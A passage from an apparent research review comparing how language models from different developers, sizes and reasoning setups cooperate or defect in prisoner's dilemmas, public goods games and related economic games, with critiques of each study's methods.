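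The patterns also don't correspond very closely to which company made the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 60.9 per cent in round nine to 32.2 per cent in round ten. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI chat model, fell from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent, much as Gemini 3 Pro did.

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) told five models that a prisoner's dilemma would last exactly ten rounds, and paired each model with itself and with every other. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which come from four different developers, cooperated in every round of every game, including the last. Only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round. The study covered only 15 pairings, but GPT-5's cooperation in the first nine rounds contrasts sharply with GPT-5 Nano's near-constant defection in Affonso's games, even though the two models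 share a developer and a generation.

### How much the developer explains

Affonso writes that the developer explains more of the variance in cooperation than a model's size, reasoning capability or generation does. The supplementary table cited for this claim lists averages for each developer but no results for the other three factors, and Affonso ran no regression to compare them. Affonso also explains in the supplement that there are too few models per developer for formal tests.

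In a rough check using the published rates, differences between the seven developers' averages account for about 40 per cent of the variance in cooperation among the 25 models. Sorting the models at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for about 25 per cent. The nine frontier models averaged 55 per cent cooperation and the other sixteen averaged 30 per cent. Separating these two groups accounts for 36 per cent of the variance, while a random split would account for only about 4 per cent. Frontier status therefore predicts a model's cooperation about as well as its developer does, and because it uses two groups rather than seven, much less of the fit is likely to be due to chance.

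Even this split is hard to interpret, because the frontier models met different opponents. Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72 per cent of the rounds it was responding to, compared with 50 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's. Haiku cooperated 68.5 per cent of the time after cooperation and 5.1 per cent after defection. If both models had kept their response rates but faced opponents who cooperated half the time, Opus would have cooperated about 49 per cent of the time and Haiku about 37 per cent, shrinking the gap from 32 points to 12. This adjustment probably goes too far, since opponents like tit-for-tat cooperate partly because the model does. Different opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low cooperation, because it cooperated only 2.1 per cent of the time even after its opponent had cooperated.

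Sample sizes also vary, from 56 cooperation games for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 616 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each of the four frontier Claude models has a margin of error of roughly seven or eight points, which is too wide to rank them against each other.

Affonso tests the effect of reasoning even less than the effect of size. Each model is labeled yes or no for reasoning, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are labeled yes. GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro are labeled no, although all three reason before answering by default. Any comparison based on these labels would therefore group some reasoning models with the non-reasoning ones.

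Comparisons between matched models with and without reasoning are more useful. Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time with reasoning off and 39.3 per cent with it on. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 28.5 and 26.5 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, cooperated slightly more than the chat model DeepSeek-V3, at 36.6 per cent compared with 31.0. In these repeated games, writing out the reasoning made little difference to cooperation, while differences between releases were often 20 percentage points or more. This favours the view that training choices decide how a model plays. However, cooperation can benefit a player when a game repeats, so better reasoners had less reason to abandon it than they would in a single round.

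### Games without a stated aim

Affonso used no system prompt, and the prompts state no goal. Affonso planned versions that state one but did not run them at scale. The cooperation rates therefore show how models play without a stated goal, which is when a developer's training can influence their play most.

Adding one sentence to a prompt can change how a model plays. Pal and colleagues asked five models for their moves in a repeated dilemma, 50 times for each possible result of the previous round. When the prompt stated no goal, every model kept cooperating after mutual cooperation. When the researchers added "Maximize your own number of points," Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting almost always. Llama cooperated until the other player defected and then stopped, while GPT-5 kept cooperating under some conditions.

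The change goes further than the payoffs justify. The game lasted "several rounds" with no announced end, and constant defection is a poor way to maximise points against a partner who reciprocates. The three models may have taken the sentence as a request to be selfish, without working out which strategy would earn them the most points. Either way, a user could override the default their developers had trained into them with six words. Most of the differences between developers' models also disappear in one-shot dilemmas when researchers tell the models to maximise their points, because nearly all of them then defect.

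### Training the same model in different ways

Commercial models differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of training. A better experiment starts with one model and changes only its training. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers did this with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by training copies of it to play social dilemmas against each other.

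Copies trained with group relative policy optimisation, a common method for training reasoning models, became a threat that other players had to guard against. When the researchers instead rewarded each copy with the sum of both players' points, the copies learned to cooperate. Copies trained with a third method, Advantage Alignment, cooperated with each other and with players that always cooperated, but defected against those that always defected. These results held across eight training runs with different random seeds. All the copies started with the same size and knowledge, so the differences in play came from the training objective.

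This shows that training can decide how a model plays, but not that training explains the differences between Claude, Gemini and GPT, since developers rarely train general-purpose models on prisoner's dilemmas. The nearest evidence on ordinary training comes from *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026). *Coopshift* compared three versions of the models in each of seven released families: the base model, which has learned only to continue text; the version fine-tuned on example answers; and the version further trained on preferences or rewards. The models played seven social dilemmas, six of which offered a choice between two actions.

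Showing a model more of the past rounds reduced average cooperation across those six games in every fine-tuned and every further-trained version. In six of the seven families, the drop was larger than in the base model. When shown a long history, the trained versions cooperated less on average than the base models in each of the six games. Their cooperation also fell more steeply than the base models' did when the researchers increased the payoff a player gave up by cooperating.

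Developers' later training clearly changes cooperation, as the second account requires, but the change went in the same direction in nearly every model family. If each developer's choices decided how its models play, the effects should vary more between families. The greater sensitivity to costs and past play is also roughly what the better-reasoner account predicts. The result is therefore stronger evidence that training matters than that developers differ.

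### Regard for other models

If developers train different amounts of concern for other players into their models, that concern should also appear outside formal games. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) looked for such concern in one model from each of five developers: Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers belong to Anthropic or its fellowship programme. They define welfare regard as considering, for the sake of others who may have welfare, how one's actions might benefit or harm them.

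The researchers built seven settings, each pairing the tested model with another model. In one, the tested model manages an assistant whose work attracts hostile comments, and the researchers check whether it comforts the assistant or reports the reviewer. In another, the tested model has reserved just enough computing time to finish its work, but a second agent can't run anything unless the tested model gives some up. In a third, the researchers ask the tested model to build an experiment that might distress its subject, such as a task the subject can't complete, and check whether it objects or adds safeguards.

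Opus 4.8 showed apparent regard for welfare 38 per cent of the time on average, and the other four models between 27 and 32 per cent. The models differed much more in particular cases. When the user asked for code to train a model to give positive reports about its own welfare, Claude never built it as requested. Kimi built it 66 per cent of the time, GPT 98 per cent, and Gemini and Grok every time. But GPT was the most reluctant to make false promises to a model, and built an honest alternative in 94 per cent of cases. Claude models judged the replies in these experiments without seeing which model had written them.

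The competition for computing time comes closest to a social dilemma, because helping the other agent means giving something up. Grok gave up the most, followed by GPT, with Claude in the group below them. Across settings, Claude was more generous with comfort than with resources, while GPT was more generous with resources. So the developer whose models cooperated most in Affonso's games did not lead in the setting most like those games. The study also included only one model per developer, so its results could reflect the quirks of a single release rather than a company's general approach.

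The models' roles and the labels given to other agents also affected their choices. Taken together, Claude, Gemini and GPT supported a struggling assistant 43 per cent of the time when acting as managers, but a struggling peer only 14 per cent of the time. In a test where agents competed for supplies, Claude shared with GPT-5.5 in 51 per cent of cases when the researchers labelled GPT-5.5 as Opus 4.8, but shared with Opus 4.8 in only 15 per cent when they labelled Opus 4.8 as GPT-5.5. The other agent's actual model made no significant difference.

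Cassel and colleagues caution that none of this establishes a motive. A model that comforts another may be copying human manners, avoiding anything that resembles distress, or extending its usual helpfulness to whoever is present. In the experiment-building tests, the models gave a welfare reason for 40 per cent of their protective actions, only a practical reason such as valid results for 22 per cent, and no reason for 38 per cent. Grok often gave its subjects a way to quit an impossible task but almost never explained why.

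## Does reasoning cause defection in one-shot dilemmas?

Reasoning could make every model more likely to defect, however cooperative its training made it. The best-known evidence for this comes from Li and Shirado, who made a chat model reason before answering and also compared chat models with reasoning models from the same developers. Their prompts stated no goal and described everything beyond the payoffs, even "preferable strategies", as uncertain.

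### Making GPT-4o reason before it answers

Li and Shirado began with their four-player public goods game, in which keeping the points is the dominant strategy. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. They then made it write a fixed number of reasoning steps before choosing, and asked again whenever it wrote too many or too few. With five or six steps, the cooperation rate fell by about 60 per cent, and more steps didn't raise it again. With 15 steps, GPT-4o contributed 33 per cent of the time.

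GPT-4o came up with the steps itself. In one trial, it clarified its objective, worked through what would happen if it contributed and if it kept the points, compared the two, and finished by considering the uncertainty and ensuring its self-interest. The prompt did not include an instruction to put itself first, so at least in this trial, GPT-4o supplied the goal as well as the calculation. Keeping the points was the right answer given that goal.

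Li and Shirado also let GPT-4o answer directly and then asked it to reflect on its response, consider the outcomes and answer again. This cut cooperation by 57.7 per cent, to about 41 per cent. The result is weaker than it looks because nearly all the first answers were to contribute, so anything that made GPT-4o change its answer would have lowered the rate. The request to reconsider may also have implied that the first answer was wrong. A rate of 41 out of 100 isn't clearly different from the half expected if GPT-4o had chosen its second answer at random.

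The rate after 15 steps was 33 per cent, clearly below half, so written reasoning did more than make the choices more random. However, the stepwise prompt required a structured reply, which the other games didn't, and the format could also have affected the choices.

### Four pairs of models

For the comparison between models, Li and Shirado added the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game. In the dictator game, the model has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none. Each cell below shows the result without reasoning, then with it, over 100 trials each.

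| Models | Dictator game: average points given | Prisoner's dilemma: times cooperated | Public goods game: times contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 49.6 → 42.0 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47.3 → 29.7 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 48.8 → 27.6 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41.0 → 32.1 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Cooperation fell in every comparison, but the drop in the two dilemmas ranged from 3 to 98 percentage points. The OpenAI and Google pairs account for most of the decline. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning, so its cooperation could hardly fall further. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still cooperated nearly every time with reasoning on.

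Nobody else acts in the dictator game, so a player who wanted only points would keep all 100. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in 200 trials of the two dilemmas, yet it gave away about 28 points on average in the dictator game, with little variation. Wanting more points therefore can't alone explain its defections. A player willing to share but not to be exploited would behave this way if it expected others to defect. o1 doesn't seem purely selfish either, since it kept everything in only 16 per cent of its dictator games.

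### Paying to punish

Li and Shirado also tested whether models would give up points to punish unfair behaviour. In the ultimatum game, a partner offers part of 100 points and the model names the lowest offer it would accept. Both get nothing if the offer is lower. In second-party punishment, the model has given its partner 50 points, which were doubled, and the partner has given nothing. In third-party punishment, the model learns that one participant has taken 30 points from another, who lost 50. In both punishment games, the model can give up 6 points to remove 30 from the offender. With no later rounds, a player who cared only about its own points would accept any offer and never punish.

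| Models | Ultimatum: lowest acceptable offer | Second party: times punished | Third party: times punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 10.0 → 6.8 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 9.2 → 7.6 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 10.0 → 21.9 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |

The OpenAI and Google reasoning models punished less in all three games, although o1's lower minimum offer could be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 punished less than V3 only in the second-party game, and Claude 3.7 showed the same pattern with reasoning on. Li and Shirado write in the published abstract that reasoning models "consistently reduce cooperation and norm enforcement", but their figures support this only for cooperation.

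Play in these games also fits the classical prediction much less well than play in the dilemmas. o1 paid to punish a stranger in 59 of 100 trials. R1, which defected most reliably in the dilemmas, rejected offers below about 22 points and punished every third-party offender, which put it further from classical play in both games than the chat model it was compared with.

### Groups over ten rounds

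Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four, in all five possible mixes, and had 100 groups of each mix play the public goods game for ten rounds. The all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average and the all-o1 groups earned 740. These figures appear to be each group's gain over its starting points. Each contribution turns 100 points into 200, so 40 contributions, one per player per round, would add 4,000. If so, the all-GPT-4o groups made about 39 of the 40 possible contributions and the all-o1 groups made about 7. The gap in earnings is therefore the gap in cooperation measured in points, not separate evidence that reasoning does harm.

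In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o. The payoffs guarantee that whichever model contributes less earns more, because a player who keeps the points always ends the round 100 ahead of a groupmate who contributes. But a member of an all-GPT-4o group gained about 983 points over ten rounds, compared with about 185 for a member of an all-o1 group.

The two models also became more alike as they played. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o initially contributed 95 per cent of the time and o1 20 per cent. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 more, and the group as a whole ended below 50 per cent. o1 was evidently not following a fixed rule of defection, since it also cooperated more in the single-round game when Li and Shirado gave it a larger endowment, which does not change the classical prediction.

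### Groups that choose whether to allow punishment

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found a similar difference between chat and reasoning models in a longer and more complicated game. Seven agents running the same model play 15 rounds, with no stated goal. In each round, every agent joins one of two institutions, then contributes between 0 and 20 tokens to that institution's pool. Each pool is multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the institution's members.

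Only one of the institutions allows sanctions. Its members can spend tokens from a separate allowance of 20 to reward or punish one another. Either action costs one token. A reward gives the recipient one token, and a punishment takes away three. Agents can see what others did in earlier rounds, but the researchers shuffle the agents' labels every round so nobody can build a reputation. If everybody in the sanctioning institution contributes everything, each agent gets 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if nobody contributes.

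| Model | Average contribution | Standard deviation | Joined sanctioning institution (%) | Contributed 5 or less (%) | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 2.81 | 99.6 | 0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 2.40 | 58.9 | 0 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 1.29 | 98.5 | 0 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 1.70 | 97.5 | 0 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 8.58 | 70.5 | 29.5 | 37.0 |
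| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 1.00 | 100 | 0 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 1.23 | 42.9 | 7.2 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 9.78 | 47.6 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 8.19 | 28.0 | 69.3 | 39.8 |

All four chat models contributed more than all the reasoning models. People contributed 18.3 tokens in the experiment this one adapts, close to Llama's average. But they punished 1.66 times for every reward, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the game's parameters and rewrote the prompt as a story for Llama and o1-mini, and the contrast between the two models largely remained.

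Within o3-mini, average contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.28 tokens to 11.07 to 12.57. If reasoning before an answer simply caused defection, they should have fallen. At low effort, the agents mostly contributed about 10 tokens, but at high effort 66 per cent of contributions were 15 tokens or more and 30 per cent were 5 or less, so very few were near the average. Because of the cost, o3-mini at high effort and o1-preview had only one run each, compared with five for each of the other models, so one more run at high effort could erase the trend.

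o3-mini's groups contributed more but didn't end up richer, because they spent so much on punishment. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, but each token spent on punishment reduces the group's total by four. At medium effort, where every agent joined the sanctioning institution, average contributions of 11.07 would have left each agent with about 46.6 tokens a round without punishment. The actual average was 41.5, so punishment destroyed about five tokens per agent per round. A selfish player with no reputation to protect has little reason to spend tokens on punishment.

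The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the agents' written justifications into categories. Agents in groups whose cooperation grew used cooperative arguments 63.4 percentage points more often than agents in groups whose cooperation collapsed. Agents in the collapsing groups cited equilibrium play and free-riding more often. These justifications fit the idea that reasoning models defect because they calculate, but an agent can write a justification for a choice it would have made anyway.

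*Corrupted by Reasoning* is weaker evidence about one-shot dilemmas than its title might suggest, because its game is repeated and includes sanctions. Both give a self-interested agent reasons to contribute, so a low contribution isn't necessarily the better calculated one. The setting matters a lot. DeepSeek-V3 contributed steadily in this game but kept its points 77 per cent of the time in Li and Shirado's single-round games.

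### The disputed human parallel

Li and Shirado took their title from a 2012 paper by David Rand and colleagues, who argued that people give spontaneously and become greedy when they take time to calculate. The experiments behind this claim, which Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014) describe in *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, used a four-player public goods game that returned half of each contribution to the giver, as Li and Shirado's does. People contributed more when they had to decide quickly than when they were told to reflect. The usual explanation is that cooperation tends to benefit people in everyday life, so they bring the habit into the laboratory.

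Psychologists still disagree about whether deliberation makes people less cooperative. People who feel torn take longer to decide, so a correlation between speed and generosity may reflect how conflicted they felt rather than how intuitively they chose, as *Spontaneous Giving under Structural Inequality* discusses. Experiments that impose a time limit avoid this problem, but many participants in the key studies missed the limit, and the effect appeared only when researchers excluded them, according to *Is intuition really cooperative?* (Isler, Maule and Starmer, 2018). The improved tests in that paper did support the effect.

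In *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, Cone and Rand (2014) found that time pressure increased cooperation when they presented the game as a competition, but not when they presented it in the standard way. Capraro and Cococcioni (2016) most directly challenge the idea that reasoning causes defection. In *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, they put people under extreme time pressure and found that the fastest reactions tended to be selfish. On their account, cooperation appears only after some deliberation.

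Even if the human effect is real, it applies poorly to most of Li and Shirado's comparisons. OpenAI trained o1 differently from GPT-4o, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of more time to think. The experiment in which GPT-4o wrote out its steps is a closer match, because the same model decided with and without them. DeepSeek-V3 doesn't fit the pattern at all, because it acted greedily without reasoning first. Cone and Rand also note that experience with laboratory games weakens the effect of time pressure in people. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about these games, so they may resemble experienced players more than new ones.

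Li and Shirado suggest that models give spontaneously because human feedback rewards cooperative answers, and become greedy when they reason because reasoning techniques descend from programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The feedback explanation is plausible for GPT-4o but doesn't account for DeepSeek-V3's behaviour. The poker explanation seems weak, because GPT-4o defected when it was only asked to write out its steps, and the maths and code problems used in reasoning training have no opponent to beat.

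### Separating the possible causes

A reasoning model could defect more than a chat model because it writes out reasoning before each answer, because reasoning training changed its weights, or because the two models differ in some other way. Most of the comparisons change more than one of these factors.

| Comparison | Written reasoning differs | Reasoning training differs | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
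| GPT-4o, direct or in steps | Yes | No | Reply format |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off or on | Yes | No | None known |
| o3-mini at three effort levels | Yes | No | None known |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Yes | Yes | Rest of the later training |
| GPT-4o and o1; Gemini Flash and Flash Thinking | Yes | Yes | Mostly unpublished |

Written reasoning can cause defection, but how much depends on the model. Only the comparisons of the same model with and without written reasoning isolate its effect. In the single-round public goods game, it cut cooperation by 63 percentage points in GPT-4o and by 6 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A likely reason for the difference is that the prompt doesn't state a goal, so a model that reasons about it has to choose one, and developers may have trained GPT-4o and Claude to choose different goals.

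Results from repeated games are similarly mixed. Turning reasoning on barely changed cooperation in Affonso's tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it raised both models' scores on games of strategic depth. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), some open models cooperated 100 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma with or without a written chain of thought, but writing one lowered Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in a trust game by 93.1 points.

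Contribution rates fell sharply from GPT-4o to o1 and from Gemini Flash to Flash Thinking, but these comparisons can't show which cause was responsible. GPT-4o's rate fell to 33 per cent when it reasoned in writing, compared with 20 per cent for o1. This suggests that written reasoning could account for much of the gap between the two models, though they may have reached similar rates for different reasons.

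None of these studies fully isolates the effect of reasoning training. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 from the same base model, which removes many other differences, but R1 also writes out its reasoning when it answers. The drop from 23 contributions by V3 to none by R1 could come from the training or from the written reasoning. A clean test would train two copies of one base model, one with reasoning problems and one without, and have both answer in the same way.

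Liu and colleagues provide a partial test, since they asked every version of their open models for a short rationale before its choice. In single decisions, the versions trained further on preferences or rewards cooperated 8.6 percentage points more than the fine-tuned versions in the public goods game and 1.7 points less in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Across the six games with two actions, they cooperated about two points more on average.

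Much of this further training taught the models to give preferred answers rather than solve problems, so it is only a rough stand-in for reasoning training. But it shows that optimising a model for rewards needn't make it defect in a single round. In one model family that Liu and colleagues followed through seven stages, reinforcement learning on following instructions raised cooperation in both single-round and repeated games.

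### Newer models

When Tewolde and colleagues told recent models to maximise their own points, the models defected in one-shot dilemmas whether reasoning was on or off. That leaves less room for reasoning to increase defection, the effect Li and Shirado found. But Li and Shirado didn't give their models a goal, so this result doesn't settle what newer models do without one.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a repeat. It compared Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o with three models that have built-in reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. Those three have since had successors. Each model played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents. Both players earned 5 points if they cooperated and 3 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the other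 player earned 2. Some opponents were generous, always rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection. Others were extortionate, cooperating just enough to keep the model cooperating while they took advantage of it.

Cooperation didn't fall overall. Claude's cooperation rate went from 56.8 to 56.7 per cent, while OpenAI's rose from 42.9 per cent for GPT-4o to 54.4 per cent for GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 cooperated 52.3 per cent of the time. The newer models cooperated 91.2 per cent of the time with generous opponents and 17.7 per cent with extortionate ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because everything else about the models changed too. The researchers also asked the newer models to explain every choice, but didn't ask the older ones for explanations in the main runs.

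As a check, de Melo and colleagues included the harmony game, in which cooperation is the dominant strategy and there is no dilemma. The older models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, and some of them were apparently trying to match an uncooperative opponent. The newer models cooperated every time. This suggests that reasoning makes models pay more attention to payoffs, which favour defection in a one-shot dilemma and cooperation here, rather than simply making them less generous. The newer models still did better than the older ones when their reasoning budgets were reduced, which de Melo and colleagues take as a sign that some of the improvement comes from training and not from the reasoning written before each answer. They say a proper test would vary the reasoning budget within one fixed model.

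The last of the 20 rounds comes closest to a one-shot dilemma. Against generous opponents, GPT-5.2 always defected in that round and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated with opponents that had a good reputation, but only sometimes with those that had a bad one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had split the same way in Li and Shirado's single-round games, where o1 mostly defected and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cooperating with its reasoning on. Reasoning models from different developers make different choices even when defection is the dominant action, so reasoning alone doesn't determine whether a model defects.

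## Do larger models play closer to equilibrium?

Models have grown larger as well as learning to reason, and a larger model might work out payoffs more accurately even without reasoning training. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) offered some early support for this, finding that models with 13 billion parameters generally played games more rationally than models with 7 billion. But three fine-tuned versions of Llama-13B also scored higher than the original, so training could raise scores without an increase in size.

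The fairest test of size compares models from the same family and release, because they share most of their data and training methods. Families play differently even after researchers account for size. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), Gemma 4 and OLMo were the most cooperative families, and Granite 4 and Nemotron ended furthest from the best group outcome. Affonso found a gap between frontier and cheaper models but did not separate the effect of size from differences in developer, price and opponents. Most of the usable evidence comes from open models, whose sizes are public.

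### The 11–20 game

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had twelve open models play five games that people had already played in experiments. Four of the models are from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and have 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (4B, 8B, 14B and 32B). Bin Tareaf turned off their optional reasoning mode.

Size had its clearest effect in a game that Arad and Rubinstein designed to measure strategic depth (*The 11–20 Money Request Game*, 2012). Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) argues that models are less likely to have memorised this game than the better-known contest to guess two-thirds of the average.

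No pair of fixed requests is an equilibrium. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11. Players can't request less than 11, so the best response to 11 is 20.

The equilibrium is therefore a mixed strategy, in which every request that a player uses must pay the same on average. Requesting 20 always pays 20. Requesting 19 pays 19 plus 20 times the probability that the other player requests 20, which equals 20 when that probability is 5 per cent. The same calculation gives the probabilities for 19, 18, 17 and 16, and the remaining 25 per cent goes to 15. Requesting 14 would then pay only 19 on average, so an equilibrium player never requests it.

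| Request | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (%) | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| People (%) | 13 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |

The people were 108 economics students who hadn't studied game theory. Arad and Rubinstein explain their choices with level-k reasoning, in which a level-0 player makes the naive choice, here 20, and a level-k player best-responds to a level-(k−1) player. About three quarters of the students requested 17, 18 or 19, which correspond to three, two and one steps of reasoning.

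Bin Tareaf measured the average shift needed to make a model's requests match the students' choices, as a fraction of the nine-shekel range. The distance was 0.637 for Qwen3-4B, 0.576 for 8B, 0.218 for 14B and 0.062 for 32B. The 32B model came closer to the students' choices than any other model in the study.

This is movement towards human play, and people don't play the equilibrium of this game. Exact equilibrium play would be about 0.10 away from the students' choices, further than Qwen3-32B was. The 32B model must also have been closer to equilibrium than the 4B model, but that is easy to achieve. A distance of 0.637 is possible only if the 4B model requested 11 in most of its games, and a model would score 0.576 by requesting 12 every time. Requesting 20 guarantees 20 shekels, so these were poor choices unless the model had good reason to expect its opponent to request exactly one shekel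 more.

Bin Tareaf describes the trend as an improvement in strategic depth, but level-k reasoning would make the smallest model the deepest thinker, because a request of 11 corresponds to nine steps and a request of 18 to only two. The small model was far more likely choosing badly. Students who requested 16 or lower often described their choice as a guess, and none of those who requested 15 or lower explained it as a long chain of best responses.

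A model can also play like people without best-responding to them. Against the students, requesting 17 every time would earn about 23 shekels on average, compared with about 20.3 for either copying their mix of requests or playing the equilibrium.

### The same models in other games

In the other games, the effect of size was less consistent. Bin Tareaf's public goods game has four players and ten rounds. Each contributed point returns 0.4 points to every player, so contributing nothing is the dominant strategy in the last round. The prisoner's dilemma also lasts ten rounds. Each model played against copies of itself.

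| Qwen3 model | Prisoner's dilemma: rounds cooperated (%) | Public goods, first round: share contributed (%) | Public goods, last round: share contributed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 8B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 14B | 85 | 50 | 50 |
| 32B | 95 | 15 | 0 |

Bin Tareaf writes that no other outcome had an ordering comparable to the one in the 11–20 game. However, Qwen3's contributions in the public goods game fall towards equilibrium as model size increases. In the older Qwen2.5 family, last-round contributions instead rose from 48 per cent at 7B to 79 per cent at 14B. Only the smallest Qwen3 model played the equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, yet it contributed everything in the public goods game. A single level of strategic skill seems unlikely to produce both results.

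Small changes to the prompt had larger effects than most differences in model size. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points, while the three larger models differed by only 15. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points. Models of similar size from different releases also played very differently. Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7 per cent of prisoner's dilemma rounds and Qwen2.5-7B in all of them.

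The largest model did not always follow the payoffs either. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperation was dominant in every round. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of last rounds, where defecting could only lower its score. It seems to have learned that players defect at the end of such games, and to have applied this without accounting for the changed payoffs.

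The one model with reasoning training adapted to changed payoffs much better, despite being small. R1-Distill is a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Bin Tareaf tested it on a version of the ultimatum game in which rejecting an offer paid 40 points, so the best response was to reject anything lower. R1-Distill rejected offers of 10 to 37 points more than 95 per cent of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B accepted offers of 33 and 37, and Qwen3-8B accepted all offers, even those of 10.

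Across all offers in this version, 98 per cent of R1-Distill's decisions were consistent with the payoffs, compared with a median of 61 per cent for the twelve models. This suggests that reasoning training can matter more than size when a model responds to a known offer. But the evidence comes from one model with an incomplete set of runs, and the Qwen3 models might have done as well with their reasoning mode on. R1-Distill didn't play the equilibrium in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where it cooperated in 73 per cent of rounds.

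### Larger models that always cooperate

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Paraskevas Lekeas and Giorgos Stamatopoulos found that larger models played further from equilibrium. They had four models each play 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The models answered in one word, reasoned step by step first, or reasoned after being told that the opponent wouldn't see their reasoning. The table shows their average distance from equilibrium, which is 0 if both copies always defect and 2 if both always cooperate.

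| Model | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Private reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.00 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.00 | 0.29 | 1.34 |

When the models had to answer immediately, the three larger ones cooperated in every round of every run, and the 8B model almost always defected. Reasoning moved the larger models towards equilibrium, but unevenly. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 0.44, with a standard deviation of 0.75 across runs, so it must still have cooperated heavily in some of them. The 8B model moved away from equilibrium when it reasoned privately.

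Equilibrium here means the equilibrium of a single round. The prompt includes an instruction to maximise total payoff "over many rounds" but doesn't specify when the game ends, so sustained cooperation can also be an equilibrium of the repeated game. The larger models' cooperation therefore isn't necessarily a failure to reason strategically.

#### Finding the signal

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked inside the models for the source of this cooperation. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers and produces its next word from the output of the last one. The logit lens applies that final step to the output of an earlier layer to estimate what the model would have answered if it had stopped there.

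In Llama-3-8B, about the first three quarters of the layers favored defection. The estimated probability of cooperation then rose to 0.95 before falling to 0.39 at the final layer. In Llama-3-70B, the probability also rose late, to 0.97, but ended at 0.82. In Qwen2.5-72B, it fell to 0.13 in the middle layers, rose to 0.97, and ended at 0.59.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that the size of the final fall explains which models play the equilibrium, because the three final values rank the models in the same order as their behaviour after step-by-step reasoning. This seems to be a mistake, because they describe Llama-3-70B's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation when on their own scale it is equilibrium play. Llama-3-70B therefore had the strongest internal lean towards cooperation but defected most reliably after reasoning.

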